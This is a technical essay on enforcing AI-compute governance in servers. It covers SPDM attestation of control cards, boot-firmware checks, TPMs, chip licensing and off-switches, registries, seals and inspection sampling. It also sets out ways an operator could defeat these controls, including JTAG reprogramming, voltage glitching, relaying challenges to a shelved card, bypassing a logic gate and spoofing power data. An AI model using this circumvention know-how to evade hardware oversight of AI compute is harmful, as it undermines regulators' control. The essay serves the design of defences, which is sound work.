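A host board could check its card using SPDM, a standard protocol that lets one component authenticate another, so it would not need a proprietary scheme like HPE's. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2020) explains version 1.0, in which one component, the requester, sends a series of requests and the other, the responder, answers them.

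1. The two components agree on a version of SPDM and on the algorithms for hashes and signatures. The responder also lists the optional features it supports.
2. The requester obtains the responder's certificates. The device certificate contains the responder's public key and should give its maker, product and serial number. Another key has signed that certificate, and the chain of signatures leads back to a root certificate that the requester already trusts. Anyone can copy a certificate, so this step alone does not identify the device.
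3. The requester sends a random number as a challenge. The responder adds its own random number and signs the result together with the earlier messages. Only a device with the matching private key can produce this signature.
4. The requester asks for measurements, which are usually hashes of firmware and settings. The responder signs these too. Some responders can recompute the measurements on request, while others only return values stored earlier.

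The requester then compares the measurements with the values it expects and acts on the result.

SPDM works in either direction. DMTF includes BMCs among the components that may have to prove their identity, so a chip on the host board could act as the requester and the control card as the responder. But most SPDM commands are optional, and DMTF leaves the requester to decide whether a responder supports enough of them. DMTF's threat model excludes a responder that stops answering, so the host board would have to treat silence or a refusal as a failed check.

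### The card is usually the verifier

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, 2023) sets out the requirements of a general model for using such exchanges inside a server. In this model, the platform finds each device, collects its signed measurements and compares them with a reference list. It then admits, limits, isolates or disables the device.

*Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021), an unfinished draft, describes three ways to do this. With *pre-boot attestation*, a platform root of trust holds each peripheral device in reset and releases it only after obtaining its measurements. If the measurements are wrong, the root of trust can keep the device in reset, restore its firmware or raise an alert. It should repeat the process whenever the device resets. With *post-boot attestation*, the root of trust collects the measurements after the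 devices have started, which suits devices that can't respond while in reset. With *on-demand attestation*, a verifier outside the server challenges each device, and the BMC only relays the messages.

A regulator would like to apply pre-boot attestation to the control card, but on a DC-SCM server the platform root of trust is usually on that card. Andersen and Edery cite DC-SCM as an example of a design that separates the root of trust from the main board. According to Electronic Design, DC-SCM 2.0 calls for a hardware root of trust to attest the BMC and the UEFI firmware. An operator who replaces the card therefore chooses the new root of trust and its list of acceptable firmware. HPE's servers follow the same pattern, since iLO authenticates option cards over SPDM.

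On-demand attestation does not require trusting the BMC. But if the outside verifier challenges only the network adapters and drives, it can receive accurate responses from all of them and still miss a change of control card.

The public demonstrations also put the verifier on the card. AMI (2023) announced a demonstration with Lattice for that October's Open Compute Project summit, using third-party DC-SCM 2.0 cards. A Lattice Mach-NX chip on the card ran AMI's firmware and served as the root of trust. The chip attested the UEFI and BMC firmware, and used SPDM over MCTP for peripherals. A second Lattice chip simulated the host board at the other end of the LTPI link. AMI says the link carries the root of trust's commands to the host board and filters traffic there, but does not describe the simulated host board challenging the card.

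Lattice Semiconductor doesn't say which side was the verifier in its video on "Device Attestation" over LTPI. "Device" here usually means a peripheral, so the card was probably the verifier there too. The host board could check the card using the same messages over the same link as in these demonstrations, with the roles reversed. Palmer's requirements would allow this, since they let a platform's verifier be in the main processor, a trusted BMC or a dedicated device.

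### A host board that challenges its card

No published DC-SCM server appears to include such a check, but a designer could build one mostly from existing parts. In this design, the host board has an additional security chip, the *checker*, and an outside *authority* decides which cards and firmware are acceptable. The server would start as follows, in a sequence based on the Argus startup sequence.

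1. The checker starts, verifies its own firmware and keeps the processors' main power supplies off.
2. The card starts as usual, reads the host board's FRU record and turns on standby power.
3. Once LTPI is running, the checker sends its SPDM requests over the link's I2C channel.
4. The card's root of trust returns its certificates, signs the checker's random number and reports hashes of the firmware on the card.
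5. The checker confirms that the authority has signed a certificate for this card's key and has approved these firmware hashes.
6. If everything matches, the checker allows the main supplies to turn on. It repeats the challenge when the link restarts and at random intervals, in case the card loads different firmware later.

The checker must control the power directly. On Argus, the host board's CPLD turns on the main supplies, and a designer could simply program that CPLD to wait for the checker's approval. But anyone who reprogrammed the CPLD could remove the wait. It would be safer to put a simple logic gate between the CPLD and the supplies:

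main power on = CPLD's request AND checker's approval.

A resistor would hold the approval signal at "off" unless the checker turned it on, so the processors would stay off while the checker was dead or restarting.

The checker needs no secret key to verify the card. It needs the authority's public key, which anyone may read but the operator must not be able to replace. It would also need a private key of its own if it had to send signed evidence to the authority. A reasonable division of control would be:

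| Item | Where the checker keeps it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority's public key | Write-once memory | Nobody |
| Checker's private key | Protected internal memory | Nobody |
| Checker's firmware | Internal flash | Authority, with a signed update |
| Approved firmware hashes | Internal flash | Authority, with a signed update |
| Oldest acceptable firmware version | Counter that can only increase | Authority |
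| Record of failed checks | Internal flash | Checker |

Spare write-once slots for other public keys would let the authority retire a stolen key. The version counter would stop the operator from reinstalling an older signed release.

A regulator would also have to decide what happens when the check fails. The strictest rule keeps the processors off but leaves standby power on, so a technician can still reach the BMC and repair it. This will sometimes stop an honest operator's server. HPE reports that some of its Gen11 servers occasionally halted with an SPDM authentication failure during frequent restarts, until a firmware update fixed the problem. In a later notice, HPE reports that firmware updates could cause the same halt on servers with another version of iLO 6. If one startup check in 10,000 failed by mistake, restarting a cluster with 25,000 control cards would stop

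25,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2.5 servers on average.

A cluster with spare servers can tolerate that. A faulty update that stopped every server at once would be much worse, so the authority would need to test new releases and introduce them gradually.

A grace period would also reduce the damage. The checker could let a server run for 24 hours after a failed check while someone investigated. It would have to record how much of that time had passed in memory that survives a restart. Otherwise, the operator could restart the server every 23 hours and never reach the limit.

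### Attacks from the substitute card

The card's JTAG access is the most obvious weakness in this design. If the JTAG port connected to the checker, a substitute card could turn on standby power, overwrite the checker's logic with a version that approves everything, and then start the server. The operator would need to do this only once for each host board.

The designer can avoid connecting the checker to the JTAG port that the card uses. If the factory still needs a JTAG connection to the checker for testing, it should disable that connection before shipping the board. Palmer lists disabling JTAG as one safeguard against a hostile supply chain. The card can also communicate with chips on the host board over the SPI bus and some I2C buses, so the designer would have to close any route through these buses to the checker's memory.

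*Locked configuration* would protect the checker even if the designer missed one of these routes. The checker would accept new firmware or logic only if it had the authority's signature and a high enough version number. It would also prevent anyone from reading its private key or using debugging commands to change its behavior.

Engineers often want to be able to reprogram the chips around the LTPI link. Antmicro says the FPGAs at the two ends can support various server configurations by "simply switching the FPGA payloads", meaning the logic loaded into them. The open card that Antmicro (2025) released also lets developers reprogram its main processor and FPGA over JTAG by default. This is convenient for development, but a governance card would have to ship with that access closed.

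The host board can keep a reprogrammable LTPI chip if the checker is separate. An altered LTPI chip could drop or change the SPDM messages, but the checker would then reject the card. The altered chip still couldn't turn on the processors if the logic gate came after every chip that the card can reprogram.

Suitable parts may already exist. Lattice Semiconductor publishes a reference design for the logic chips on both boards, with a guide for its MachXO3D. The Argus card uses the same chip, which protects itself with secure boot. The MachXO3D may not have enough capacity to process certificates as well, in which case the host board would need a small security processor like the one on the card.

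The card controls standby power, so a substitute card could switch off a checker that ran on it, but the logic gate would then keep the processors off too. The greater danger is that the card could cause brief drops in voltage by switching standby power rapidly. Attackers have long used such drops to make security chips skip an instruction, such as the one that acts on a failed signature check. A substitute card could repeat the attempt thousands of times overnight.

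The checker should therefore have its own small regulator, connected to the server's 12-volt supply before the fuse that feeds the card. The card then couldn't turn off the checker or easily disturb its voltage. The checker could also detect when someone removed the card, as long as the server was still plugged in. But replacing the card normally requires unplugging the server, so the checker would still have to challenge the card every time power returned.

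It is harder to stop a substitute card from relaying the host board's challenges to the original, governed card. The original card could sit powered on a shelf, no longer controlling the server, and answer each challenge that the substitute forwarded over a network cable. Binding each card to one host board would not help, because the answers would come from the right card.

A strict time limit is unlikely to reveal the relay, because a short network cable adds very little delay compared with the cryptographic operations, which take much longer than ordinary messages. Their duration varies so widely between components that DMTF has each responder declare how long it needs. The checker would need evidence that the card answering the challenge also controls the server, for example by requiring a cryptographic code with every power and reset command. LTPI has no field for such codes, so adding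 them would require changing the link.

A relay is still much more work than a plain card swap, because the operator must build an adapter and keep thousands of removed cards running.

### When the operator alters the host board

All of this assumes that the operator leaves the host board alone. A technician who finds the logic gate could solder a wire across it, and the processors would then start regardless of the checker's result. At an hour per board, this would take about as long as changing every card, by the earlier estimate. The operator could also replace the checker with an otherwise identical chip containing a different public key.

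The board's maker can make this work slower and riskier by burying the important wires in the middle layers of the circuit board, or by covering the chips in hard resin. Both measures also make legitimate repairs harder. An inspector could look for new solder or broken seals, but would have to open a sample of servers.

It would be better if the checker supplied a secret that the server needed, because a wire can imitate an "on" signal but not a secret. For example, the checker could hold the key to encrypted UEFI firmware and release it only to an approved card. But an operator who supplies the card could also supply unencrypted firmware, which needs no key. The secret would help only if a chip that the operator can't replace or reprogram required it. In practice, that chip would have to be the processor or the AI chip.

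A company that designs its own host boards could leave out the checker. For servers bought from an independent maker, a well-built checker would stop an operator from simply plugging in an ordinary card. It would probably defeat a small operator and force a large one to modify thousands of boards, which would involve more people and leave more physical evidence.

### Repairs and resale

Control cards will fail, and an honest operator needs to replace them quickly. HPE's scheme allows this by letting the operator's own administrator approve the new card. A governance scheme could instead let the operator decide when to replace a card and which approved spare to use, but allow only the authority to approve cards and firmware versions.

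Technicians could then make routine repairs without seeking permission on the day. Suppose a cluster with 25,000 control cards keeps 500 spares, or 2 percent. The authority signs a certificate for each spare before delivery. When a card fails, the technician installs any of the spares, and the checker accepts it after verifying the authority's signature and the firmware hashes. If the operator buys and installs an ordinary card instead, the processors stay off because the card has no such certificate.

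SPDM already allows this. A component can store up to eight certificate chains in numbered slots. Slot 0 is for the manufacturer, and an owner can install its own certificates in slots 1 to 7. The authority and the operator could each use one of these slots to certify the same device key. SPDM 1.0 did not define how to install or remove these certificates, but later versions added commands for both. An operator who deleted the authority's certificate could not forge a new one, so the card would fail the check.

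Withdrawing approval is harder. If someone extracted a card's private key, the authority would want every checker to reject that card, but the operator controls the network that would deliver the revocation message. Certificates that expire would force the operator to collect new ones. However, DMTF observes that most SPDM components have no real-time clock, and recommends a final validity date of 31 December 9999 so that the date has no effect. To enforce expiry, the checker would need a clock that the operator can't reset, or a counter of running hours.

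Expiring certificates would also give the authority a way to shut down the whole cluster by refusing to renew them. An operator might reasonably object to this, especially if the authority were a foreign government. With certificates that never expire, the authority could block new cards and firmware but could not stop servers that were already working. A treaty might require several governments to sign each renewal or refusal, though this would slow decisions.

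Resale could give the new owner control over the card's firmware. Palmer lists three common ways to transfer ownership of a device. The seller can return it to a secure facility, someone can generate new ownership credentials on site, or the current owner can direct the transfer. In Palmer's model, the owner also decides who may update the device. If this applied to a governance card, an operator could sell its servers to a subsidiary, which could then authorize ordinary firmware.

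A governance card would have to separate commercial ownership from authority over the governance firmware. The buyer could replace the seller's certificate, passwords and network settings, but the authority's certificate and the checker's public key would stay the same. Andersen and Edery's draft for the Open Compute Project offers little help with the details, because its section on balancing secure boot with ownership is only a placeholder.

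A buyer in a country without the rule might want a server with no restrictions. The authority could sign a release for that host board, and the checker would store the release permanently. But the server could later return to a governed data center with its check still disabled, so the authority would have to keep its own record of every release.

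## Checks by the processor and the AI chips

An operator with a soldering iron can bypass a checker chip on the host board. Changing a key inside the main processor or an AI chip is far harder, and the server is useless without those parts. Both already use such keys to check firmware, but neither checks the control card.

### How the processor checks its boot firmware

Intel's scheme, Boot Guard, depends on fuses, which are bits that nobody can reset once a manufacturer has set them. *Intel® Boot Guard*, a chapter of *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2019), a guide from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, describes the steps.

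1. The processor's built-in low-level code loads a small module that Intel has signed. It checks the module against a hash of Intel's key inside the processor, and shuts down if the check fails.
2. The module reads a hash of the server maker's key from fuses in the chipset, a companion chip to the processor. It uses this hash to verify a signed file in flash memory, the key manifest.
3. The key manifest identifies the key that must have signed another file, the boot policy manifest.
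4. The boot policy manifest contains a hash of the first block of the UEFI firmware. If the block matches, the module lets it run.
5. The first block verifies the rest of the UEFI firmware.

Intel's module checks only the first block because checking the whole image would take too long. An operator can put new manifests in the flash, but the processor accepts them only if their signatures lead back to the fused hash.

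AMD's equivalent is Platform Secure Boot, which Cloudflare's *Anchoring Trust* describes from the customer's side. A small security processor inside the main processor starts first. It verifies a bootloader using AMD's root key, and the bootloader verifies the first block of the UEFI firmware. The main cores stay locked until that second check succeeds. The board maker signs the UEFI firmware with its own key, which AMD has certified.

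Cloudflare enabled this on a few servers and then reinstalled an older, unsigned image. The servers did not boot until the engineers wrote the signed image back through the BMC.

That recovery also shows that the check does not cover the BMC, which was running and could rewrite the flash while the processor refused to start. The processor verifies only the signed image, not the card that supplied it or the BMC's firmware, so a substitute card with a copy of that image passes.

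The fuses do more to prevent a change of host board. A server maker can choose to bind a processor to its own signing key, according to an AMD statement that ServeTheHome published. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reports that Lenovo does this on its servers with EPYC processors. Such a processor probably wouldn't start on another company's board, though it might on another Lenovo board. In the Intel design that TianoCore describes, the hash of the server maker's key is in the chipset. The chipset is normally soldered to the host board, so a new board comes with its own hash.

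### Making the boot firmware check the card

The fused key would help against a card swap if the signed UEFI firmware checked the card. The server maker could add code that sends the card an SPDM challenge, as the host-board checker would, and refuses to load the operating system without a satisfactory answer. The operator could not remove this code without invalidating the signature. The server would not need an extra chip, because the main processor can easily handle certificates.

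The operator could still install an older UEFI image that has a valid signature but no card check. AMD's fuses offer optional but crude protection against this. They store a 4-bit revision number for the signing key, and each increase sets one more bit, so a maker can apparently retire a key only about four times in a processor's life. Because the number refers to the key, blocking one old image also blocks every other image signed with that key.

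An attacker could also exploit bugs. Intel (2024) describes several defenses it has added to its signed modules, such as a second copy of the program's return addresses to expose tampering, but Intel acknowledges that such hardening can't guarantee that the code is free of bugs. The UEFI code that checked the card would be new and would probably have bugs too.

A relay to the original card on a shelf would defeat this check, as it would defeat a checker on the host board. An operator that designs its own servers may also hold the UEFI signing key, and could then sign UEFI firmware that omits the check.

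### What a TPM records

*Measured boot* keeps a record of the firmware but does not stop the boot. According to Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard*, it continues after an error because verification happens once the whole system has started.

Before each piece of firmware starts the next, it computes that piece's hash and sends it to the TPM. The TPM adds the hash to one of its registers:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece),

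where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Firmware can add to a register in this way but can't set it to a chosen value. On request, the TPM signs the register values for a verifier.

The TPM records whatever hashes it receives, so its record is reliable only if the first sender reports the correct ones. Cloudflare warns that altered firmware could send the hashes of approved firmware and run something else. According to coreboot's *Intel Trusted Execution Technology*, Intel's signed module avoids this by recording the first block of firmware before the processor's normal startup begins.

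Where the TPM is located determines whether it survives a change of hardware.

| TPM location | After a card swap | After a host board swap |
|---|---|---|
| Control card | Gone, unless the operator moves it to the new card | Still present |
| Host board | Still present | Gone |
| Inside the processor | Still present | Present if the operator keeps the processor |

A TPM that stays in the server doesn't automatically record the swap. Its registers reset when the server restarts, so they describe only the latest startup. Its identity key and a small protected storage area survive the restart. UEFI firmware could save the card's identity in that area and compare it at the next startup. A TPM inside the processor is less suitable because it usually keeps its saved data, encrypted, in the same flash chip as the UEFI firmware. On these servers that chip is on the card, so a swap could remove the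 saved record even though the processor stays.

With ordinary firmware, the TPM's registers would show little about the card. They cover the UEFI firmware, its settings and the operating system's bootloader, but not the BMC's firmware. The firmware values would change if a substitute card supplied different UEFI firmware, but would match if it supplied an exact copy. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* explains that a BMC runs separately from the host and may have its own TPM with its own chain of measurements. On a DC-SCM server, that TPM would presumably be on the card and be removed with it.

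The server maker could fill this gap with another change to the UEFI firmware, which would request the card's certificate and firmware hashes over SPDM and record them in a TPM on the host board. A different card would then produce different TPM register values. A legitimate repair that replaces the card would also change these values, so the verifier would need a list of approved cards.

Operators may soon learn more from hashes of BMC firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open chip design group's preview of talks at the Open Compute Project's October summit, lists a proposal from engineers at Microsoft and KonaSense. BMC firmware now ships as a single signed image, so its hash changes if any part changes. The engineers would hash each software package separately, combine the hashes in pairs until one remained, and record it in a TPM. An operator could then prove that the governance package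 was in the image without disclosing the other packages. For an image with 500 packages, the proof would need only nine hashes, since 2⁹ = 512.

TPMs have flaws too. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists a timing flaw in the standard reference code that could let a local attacker with elevated privileges falsify attestation keys. An operator always has elevated privileges on its own servers. The fix is a firmware update, which an operator who wanted to exploit the flaw would not install.

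### The AI chip's own root of trust

A separate root-of-trust chip has exposed wires, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass such a chip by attaching a device to its flash wiring. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that designers build into a larger chip, where the wires are much harder to reach. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA started the project in 2022, according to Microsoft's post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The full version has about 1.64 million logic gates, or under 7 million transistors at four per gate, which is a negligible addition to an AI chip with 80 billion.

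Caliptra gives each chip an identity based on a secret that the manufacturer stores in fuses in scrambled form. When the chip powers up, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the secret, derives a key from it and erases the unscrambled copy. At each later stage of startup, Caliptra derives a new secret:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next firmware),

where HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key. If anyone changes the firmware, the next secret changes, and so does the signing key that Caliptra derives from it. Altered firmware therefore can't sign statements as if it were the approved version. The calculation also includes the chip's security state, such as whether someone has unlocked its debugging features.

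A chip with Caliptra can also receive its firmware from outside. In one mode, "a BMC-like component" sends the firmware, and Caliptra verifies, measures and starts it. The control card could therefore supply the AI chip's firmware much as it supplies the processor's. The same limitation applies, because Caliptra authenticates the firmware and not the sender, so a substitute card could send identical signed files.

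Caliptra requires two signatures on its own firmware, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. The chip's fuses can also hold a hash of the owner's key, in which case Caliptra rejects firmware that owner hasn't signed. If the owner is the operator, it can't run its own firmware without the vendor's signature, but it can block a governance update by refusing to sign it. A regulator could insist on holding the owner's key itself, but the operator would then need the regulator's approval for every routine fix.

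NVIDIA's current GPUs have similar protections, which replacing the control card does not change. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPUs run only firmware signed by NVIDIA. The Linux kernel documentation page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a security processor inside the GPU that starts from permanent code as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the main processor.

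A GPU running genuine, signed firmware could still report false usage figures. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that software with enough privileges on the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's usage counters. It adds that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log.

### Running at full speed only with permission

An AI chip could use its root of trust to require the control card. The closest published design doesn't use the card. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposes firmware that stops an AI chip when it runs out of licenses. Each license is a small file that identifies one chip, has its own number and allows a set number of clock cycles. A regulator signs the license, and the chip checks it with a public key stored in its firmware. The operator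 can't replace that key, because that would invalidate the chip maker's signature on the firmware.

Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. For a chip running at 1.8 billion cycles per second, it would last

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 556,000 seconds,

or a little over six days.

A designer could adapt this so that the control card gave the permission. The authority would first *enroll* the card by certifying its key and listing the AI chips it may approve. For this, it could use a method specified by Google and AMD engineers for installing new certificates on a device and proving that the new key belongs to it. CHIPS Alliance expects the method to become part of SPDM 1.5. The server would then work as follows.

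1. Each AI chip starts in a slow mode with an allowance of zero.
2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the card with the chip's identity.
3. The card's root of trust confirms that the BMC is running approved governance firmware. It signs the random number, the chip's identity and an allowance, say ten minutes of clock cycles.
4. The chip checks the signature and the authority's certificate for the card, and then switches to full speed.
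5. The chip counts down its allowance and requests more before it runs out. If no valid answer arrives, it returns to slow mode.

Each AI chip keeps its allowance in memory that clears when the power goes off. A technician has to shut the server down to replace the card, so the AI chips always run slowly after a swap until an enrolled card responds. The random number also prevents an operator from saving up permissions, which Petrie lists as a weakness of ordinary licenses.

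The length of the allowance affects honest operators most. If 1 percent of the 25,000 cards in the cluster described earlier fail each year, that is about five cards a week. With a ten-minute allowance, each failure would quickly slow four GPUs and probably the whole training job, because the other GPUs have to wait for them. A 24-hour allowance would give technicians a day to respond, provided the failed card hadn't already taken the server down.

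Slowing the chip is gentler than stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. But the slowdown has to be severe, because 100,000 GPUs at 10 percent of normal speed could still do the work of 10,000, which is a large cluster. It would be safer to limit speed to 1 percent or to switch off the fast links between chips that large training runs depend on.

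This design has no check on the host board that the operator could bypass with a wire, but the operator could still defeat it by relaying messages to the enrolled card. If each card worked only with the chips in one server, the operator would at least have to keep every original card running.

### Off-switches throughout the chip

Petrie's firmware design depends on a few checks in a few places, so on a chip without suitable protection, the voltage attack described earlier could let altered firmware run without the license check.

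*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that spreads the check across the whole chip, using thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block generates its own random number, verifies its own license and counts down its own allowance, which is zero at power-on. Each block also performs a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's allowance runs out, that job stops and the chip's results become wrong.

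An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The public key is part of the circuit itself, so a block has no secret to steal and no key that anyone can overwrite. A block needs about 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on a chip the size of an H100, the cost is

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 percent

of the transistors.

Petrie's design is mainly meant to withstand a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips, and resisting a government is a more ambitious goal. Such a project is a much more capable attacker than an operator who swaps control cards. But Petrie reports no test of the design on a working chip. Each chip also has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which may worry an operator who keeps a secret data center offline. If thieves took the authority's private keys, they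 could license any chip that relied on those keys. If someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop working permanently.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches and three include firmware-based licensing.

### What the card would still contribute

Once an AI chip can check licenses, it doesn't need a control card to enforce them. Everything outside Petrie's security blocks is untrusted, so a license can arrive by any route. Under the 2024 design, owners of offline chips could apply for licenses by email.

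The card can still collect evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an authority could renew licenses only after auditors had received evidence that the chips were following the rules. The card could supply some of this evidence as signed records of power use and BMC settings. Swapping the card normally frees an operator from the governance firmware, but under this scheme the operator would have no new records to send, and the AI chips would stop when their current licenses ran out.

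Having the authority issue licenses also seems safer than letting the card grant permission itself, because no key in the building could approve computing. With enrolled cards, the operator of a large cluster would hold 25,000 keys that could each do so. However, enrolled cards can withdraw permission within minutes and work without contacting the authority. Neither arrangement makes the card's readings more reliable, so an operator who falsified them could still get its licenses renewed.

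### Which checks an update could add

Several of these checks could reach existing servers as firmware updates, but the regulator could not install them alone.

| Check | Who signs the firmware | Possible on existing servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor verifies UEFI firmware | Server maker | Already in use on some |
| UEFI firmware challenges the card | Server maker | Yes, if the card supports SPDM |
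| TPM records the card's identity | Server maker | Yes, if the TPM is not on the card |
| AI chip requires a license | AI chip maker | Probably, on some chips |
| AI chip requires an enrolled card | Makers of the AI chip and the card | Possibly |
| Off-switches throughout the AI chip | Not a firmware change | No |

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a chip maker could build a trial version of the licensing firmware in three months and a sturdier one in six. The chip must be able to verify its firmware, reject old versions and store a small amount of data securely. NVIDIA's public description implies that the H100 can do all three, but the amount of spare secure memory is unknown. If each license used one bit, 100 spare bits would last a little over eight years with monthly licenses and less than two years with weekly ones. A chip that requested fresh permission at every startup would avoid this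 limit.

The bigger obstacle is getting the firmware onto chips that operators already own. An operator who never installs the update keeps an unrestricted chip. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures would work well on a company that wants to buy more chips but poorly on one that obtained smuggled chips. After the update, the chip must permanently raise its minimum firmware version, or the operator could reinstall the old firmware. The chip should then sign a statement confirming this change.

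New chips could include off-switches, better-protected usage counters and a root of trust like Caliptra. Petrie estimates that a more secure hardware version of licensing is two to four years away, and older chips would remain useful for some time after that.

These checks depend on the AI chip maker being independent of the operator. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips and could sign firmware that skips the license check. For those chips, the authority would need to control one of the required signatures, or have the public key built into the circuit as Petrie proposes. Petrie also recommends that auditors take apart a sample of finished chips and compare the circuits with the approved design.

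## Detection from outside the server

An operator that designs its own servers or AI chips may be able to leave out every check described so far. An outside authority can still keep its own record of which parts belong in each server, ask for regular evidence that those parts remain installed, and send inspectors to examine the servers.

### A registry of matching parts

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a central registry of AI chips and their owners, so that the US government can check whether exported chips have moved. To reveal a card swap, a registry would have to list each server as a set of control card, host board and AI chips. An inspector could enroll the set before the server starts work:

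1. The inspector sends a random number to the card and to each AI chip, and each signs it with its secret key. A host board with its own security chip can do the same.
2. The registry stores the matching public keys as one set, along with the host board's serial number, the server's location and the approved firmware hashes.
3. The inspector seals the server and records the seal numbers.
4. The card sends its first report, and the authority checks it against the set.

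Repairs would change these sets all the time. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. In a data center with 10,000 servers and four GPUs in each, that rate gives

40,000 × 0.0045 = 180 replacements a year,

before counting failed cards, memory and power supplies. The operator would have to report the old and new part each time, or the registry would soon be full of false mismatches.

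### Missing reports

After enrollment, each card could send a signed report every hour. The report would include a random number from the authority, the card's firmware hashes, the identities of the host board and AI chips, and recent power use. Numbering the reports would make missing ones obvious. US export rules already require some approved data center operators to keep inventory logs, but those operators report only twice a year.

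An uncontrolled card can't sign these reports, so a swap causes a gap. So do network faults, power cuts and dead cards. Suppose that 1 percent of the 10,000 cards fail each year, and that the operator also swaps 10 cards. The authority then stops hearing from 110 cards, and the share that the operator swapped is

10 ÷ 110 ≈ 9 percent.

Before the reports stopped, the chance that a given card was a substitute was 0.1 percent. The missing reports raise that chance about 90-fold, to about 9 percent, so an ordinary fault is still more likely. An authority that fined the operator for every card that stopped reporting would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

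Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking AI chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An authority could investigate a control card that has stopped reporting by asking for it in the same way. A dead card would support the operator's claim that it failed, although the operator might have broken it on purpose. Checking for a replacement is more informative. If an enrolled spare starts reporting from that server within a day or two, the gap in reports probably doesn't matter much. If the server keeps drawing power and no card reports, an inspector should visit.

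### Genuine reports from a card that isn't in control

A valid report doesn't show that the card is managing the registered server, because the operator could be keeping the original card on a shelf. The card would report whatever host board it appeared to be connected to, so the operator could give it a copy of the real board's FRU record. The operator could also relay the AI chips' signatures to the card over a network.

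The authority could compare the reports with readings from its own power meter on the rack. This would expose an operator whose shelved card reported an idle server during a training run. A more careful operator could measure the real server's power draw and feed the card matching figures.

The response to a surprise command is harder to fake. The authority could tell the card to restart its server at a random time, then ask the AI chips for signed evidence that they had restarted. But equipment on the shelf could detect the command and repeat it on the real server. The test would also interrupt the operator's work. Someone probably has to inspect the card in person to be confident that it is in control.

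### The lock and the lost intrusion record

To remove the Argus card, a technician opens the chassis, lifts a tab on the rail beside the card, undoes a screw on the card's outer bracket and pulls the card out. The specification also mentions two small screws at the connector, but the removal steps omit them. Nguyen and colleagues intended the lock to prevent anyone from pulling the card out of the back of a closed server. It has no key, so it only slows down an operator who can open the lid.

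The optional intrusion switch is on the host board, but the card stores the switch's record. The BMC, or a small circuit next to it, keeps that record in SRAM, memory that needs constant power.

When the server is unplugged, the coin cell on the host board powers the card's record that the lid was opened. Removing the card cuts that power, so the record is probably lost. The substitute has no record of earlier events. It might log a new intrusion if the technician inserts it while the lid is still open, but its firmware can ignore that.

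If the operator later puts the original card back, a blank log might look suspicious, but a flat battery would also blank the log. The host board would be a better place for the record. A security chip there, with its own battery, could count lid openings and sign the total for the authority.

### Seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with containers they can't watch in person. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the inspectors' seals and 24-hour cameras, and point out that data centers usually have cameras already. They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's AI chips without detection.

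A seal across the lid of an Argus server would break whenever a technician replaced a GPU or a memory module. GPU replacements alone, at 180 a year, would break a seal about every two days. A seal over the screw on the card's bracket would break only when someone removed the card, or about 100 times a year at the failure rate assumed above. The lid seal is still useful because it can reveal a second controller or a rewired board, which the bracket seal would not reveal.

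If an inspector has to replace every broken seal, repairs will be slow. The authority could give the operator's technicians a supply of numbered seals and ask for a photograph of each one they fit. But a dishonest operator would then have genuine seals to put on after a swap.

A camera shows when someone opened the server, which a broken seal doesn't, and it may show who did it. But two control cards of the same model look identical on video. Seals and cameras are more useful when combined with each other and with the operator's repair records. If the camera shows a technician opening a server that has no repair entry for that night, the inspector knows which server to check.

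*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points to the growing use of continuous surveillance by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, as a supplement to inspections. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could replace a camera's live feed with AI-generated video. They recommend cameras that prove their identity cryptographically, with each one placed in view of at least one other.

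### How many servers to inspect

Inspecting every server would take too long, so inspectors would choose some at random. The probability of including at least one swapped card is

P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n),

where *N* is the number of servers, *m* is the number with swapped cards, *n* is the number inspected, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every inspected server has its proper card.

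This formula assumes that an inspector always recognizes a swap. If the inspector recognizes it only with probability *d*, a good approximation is

P ≈ 1 − (1 − *d* × *n*/*N*)^*m*.

Each swapped card has a probability *n*/*N* of being in the sample and, if sampled, a probability *d* of being detected. The table shows the results for *n* = 300 inspections among *N* = 10,000 servers.

| Cards swapped | Inspector recognizes every swap | Recognizes 80% | Recognizes 50% |
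|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 91% | 78% |
| 30 | 60% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 26% | 22% | 14% |

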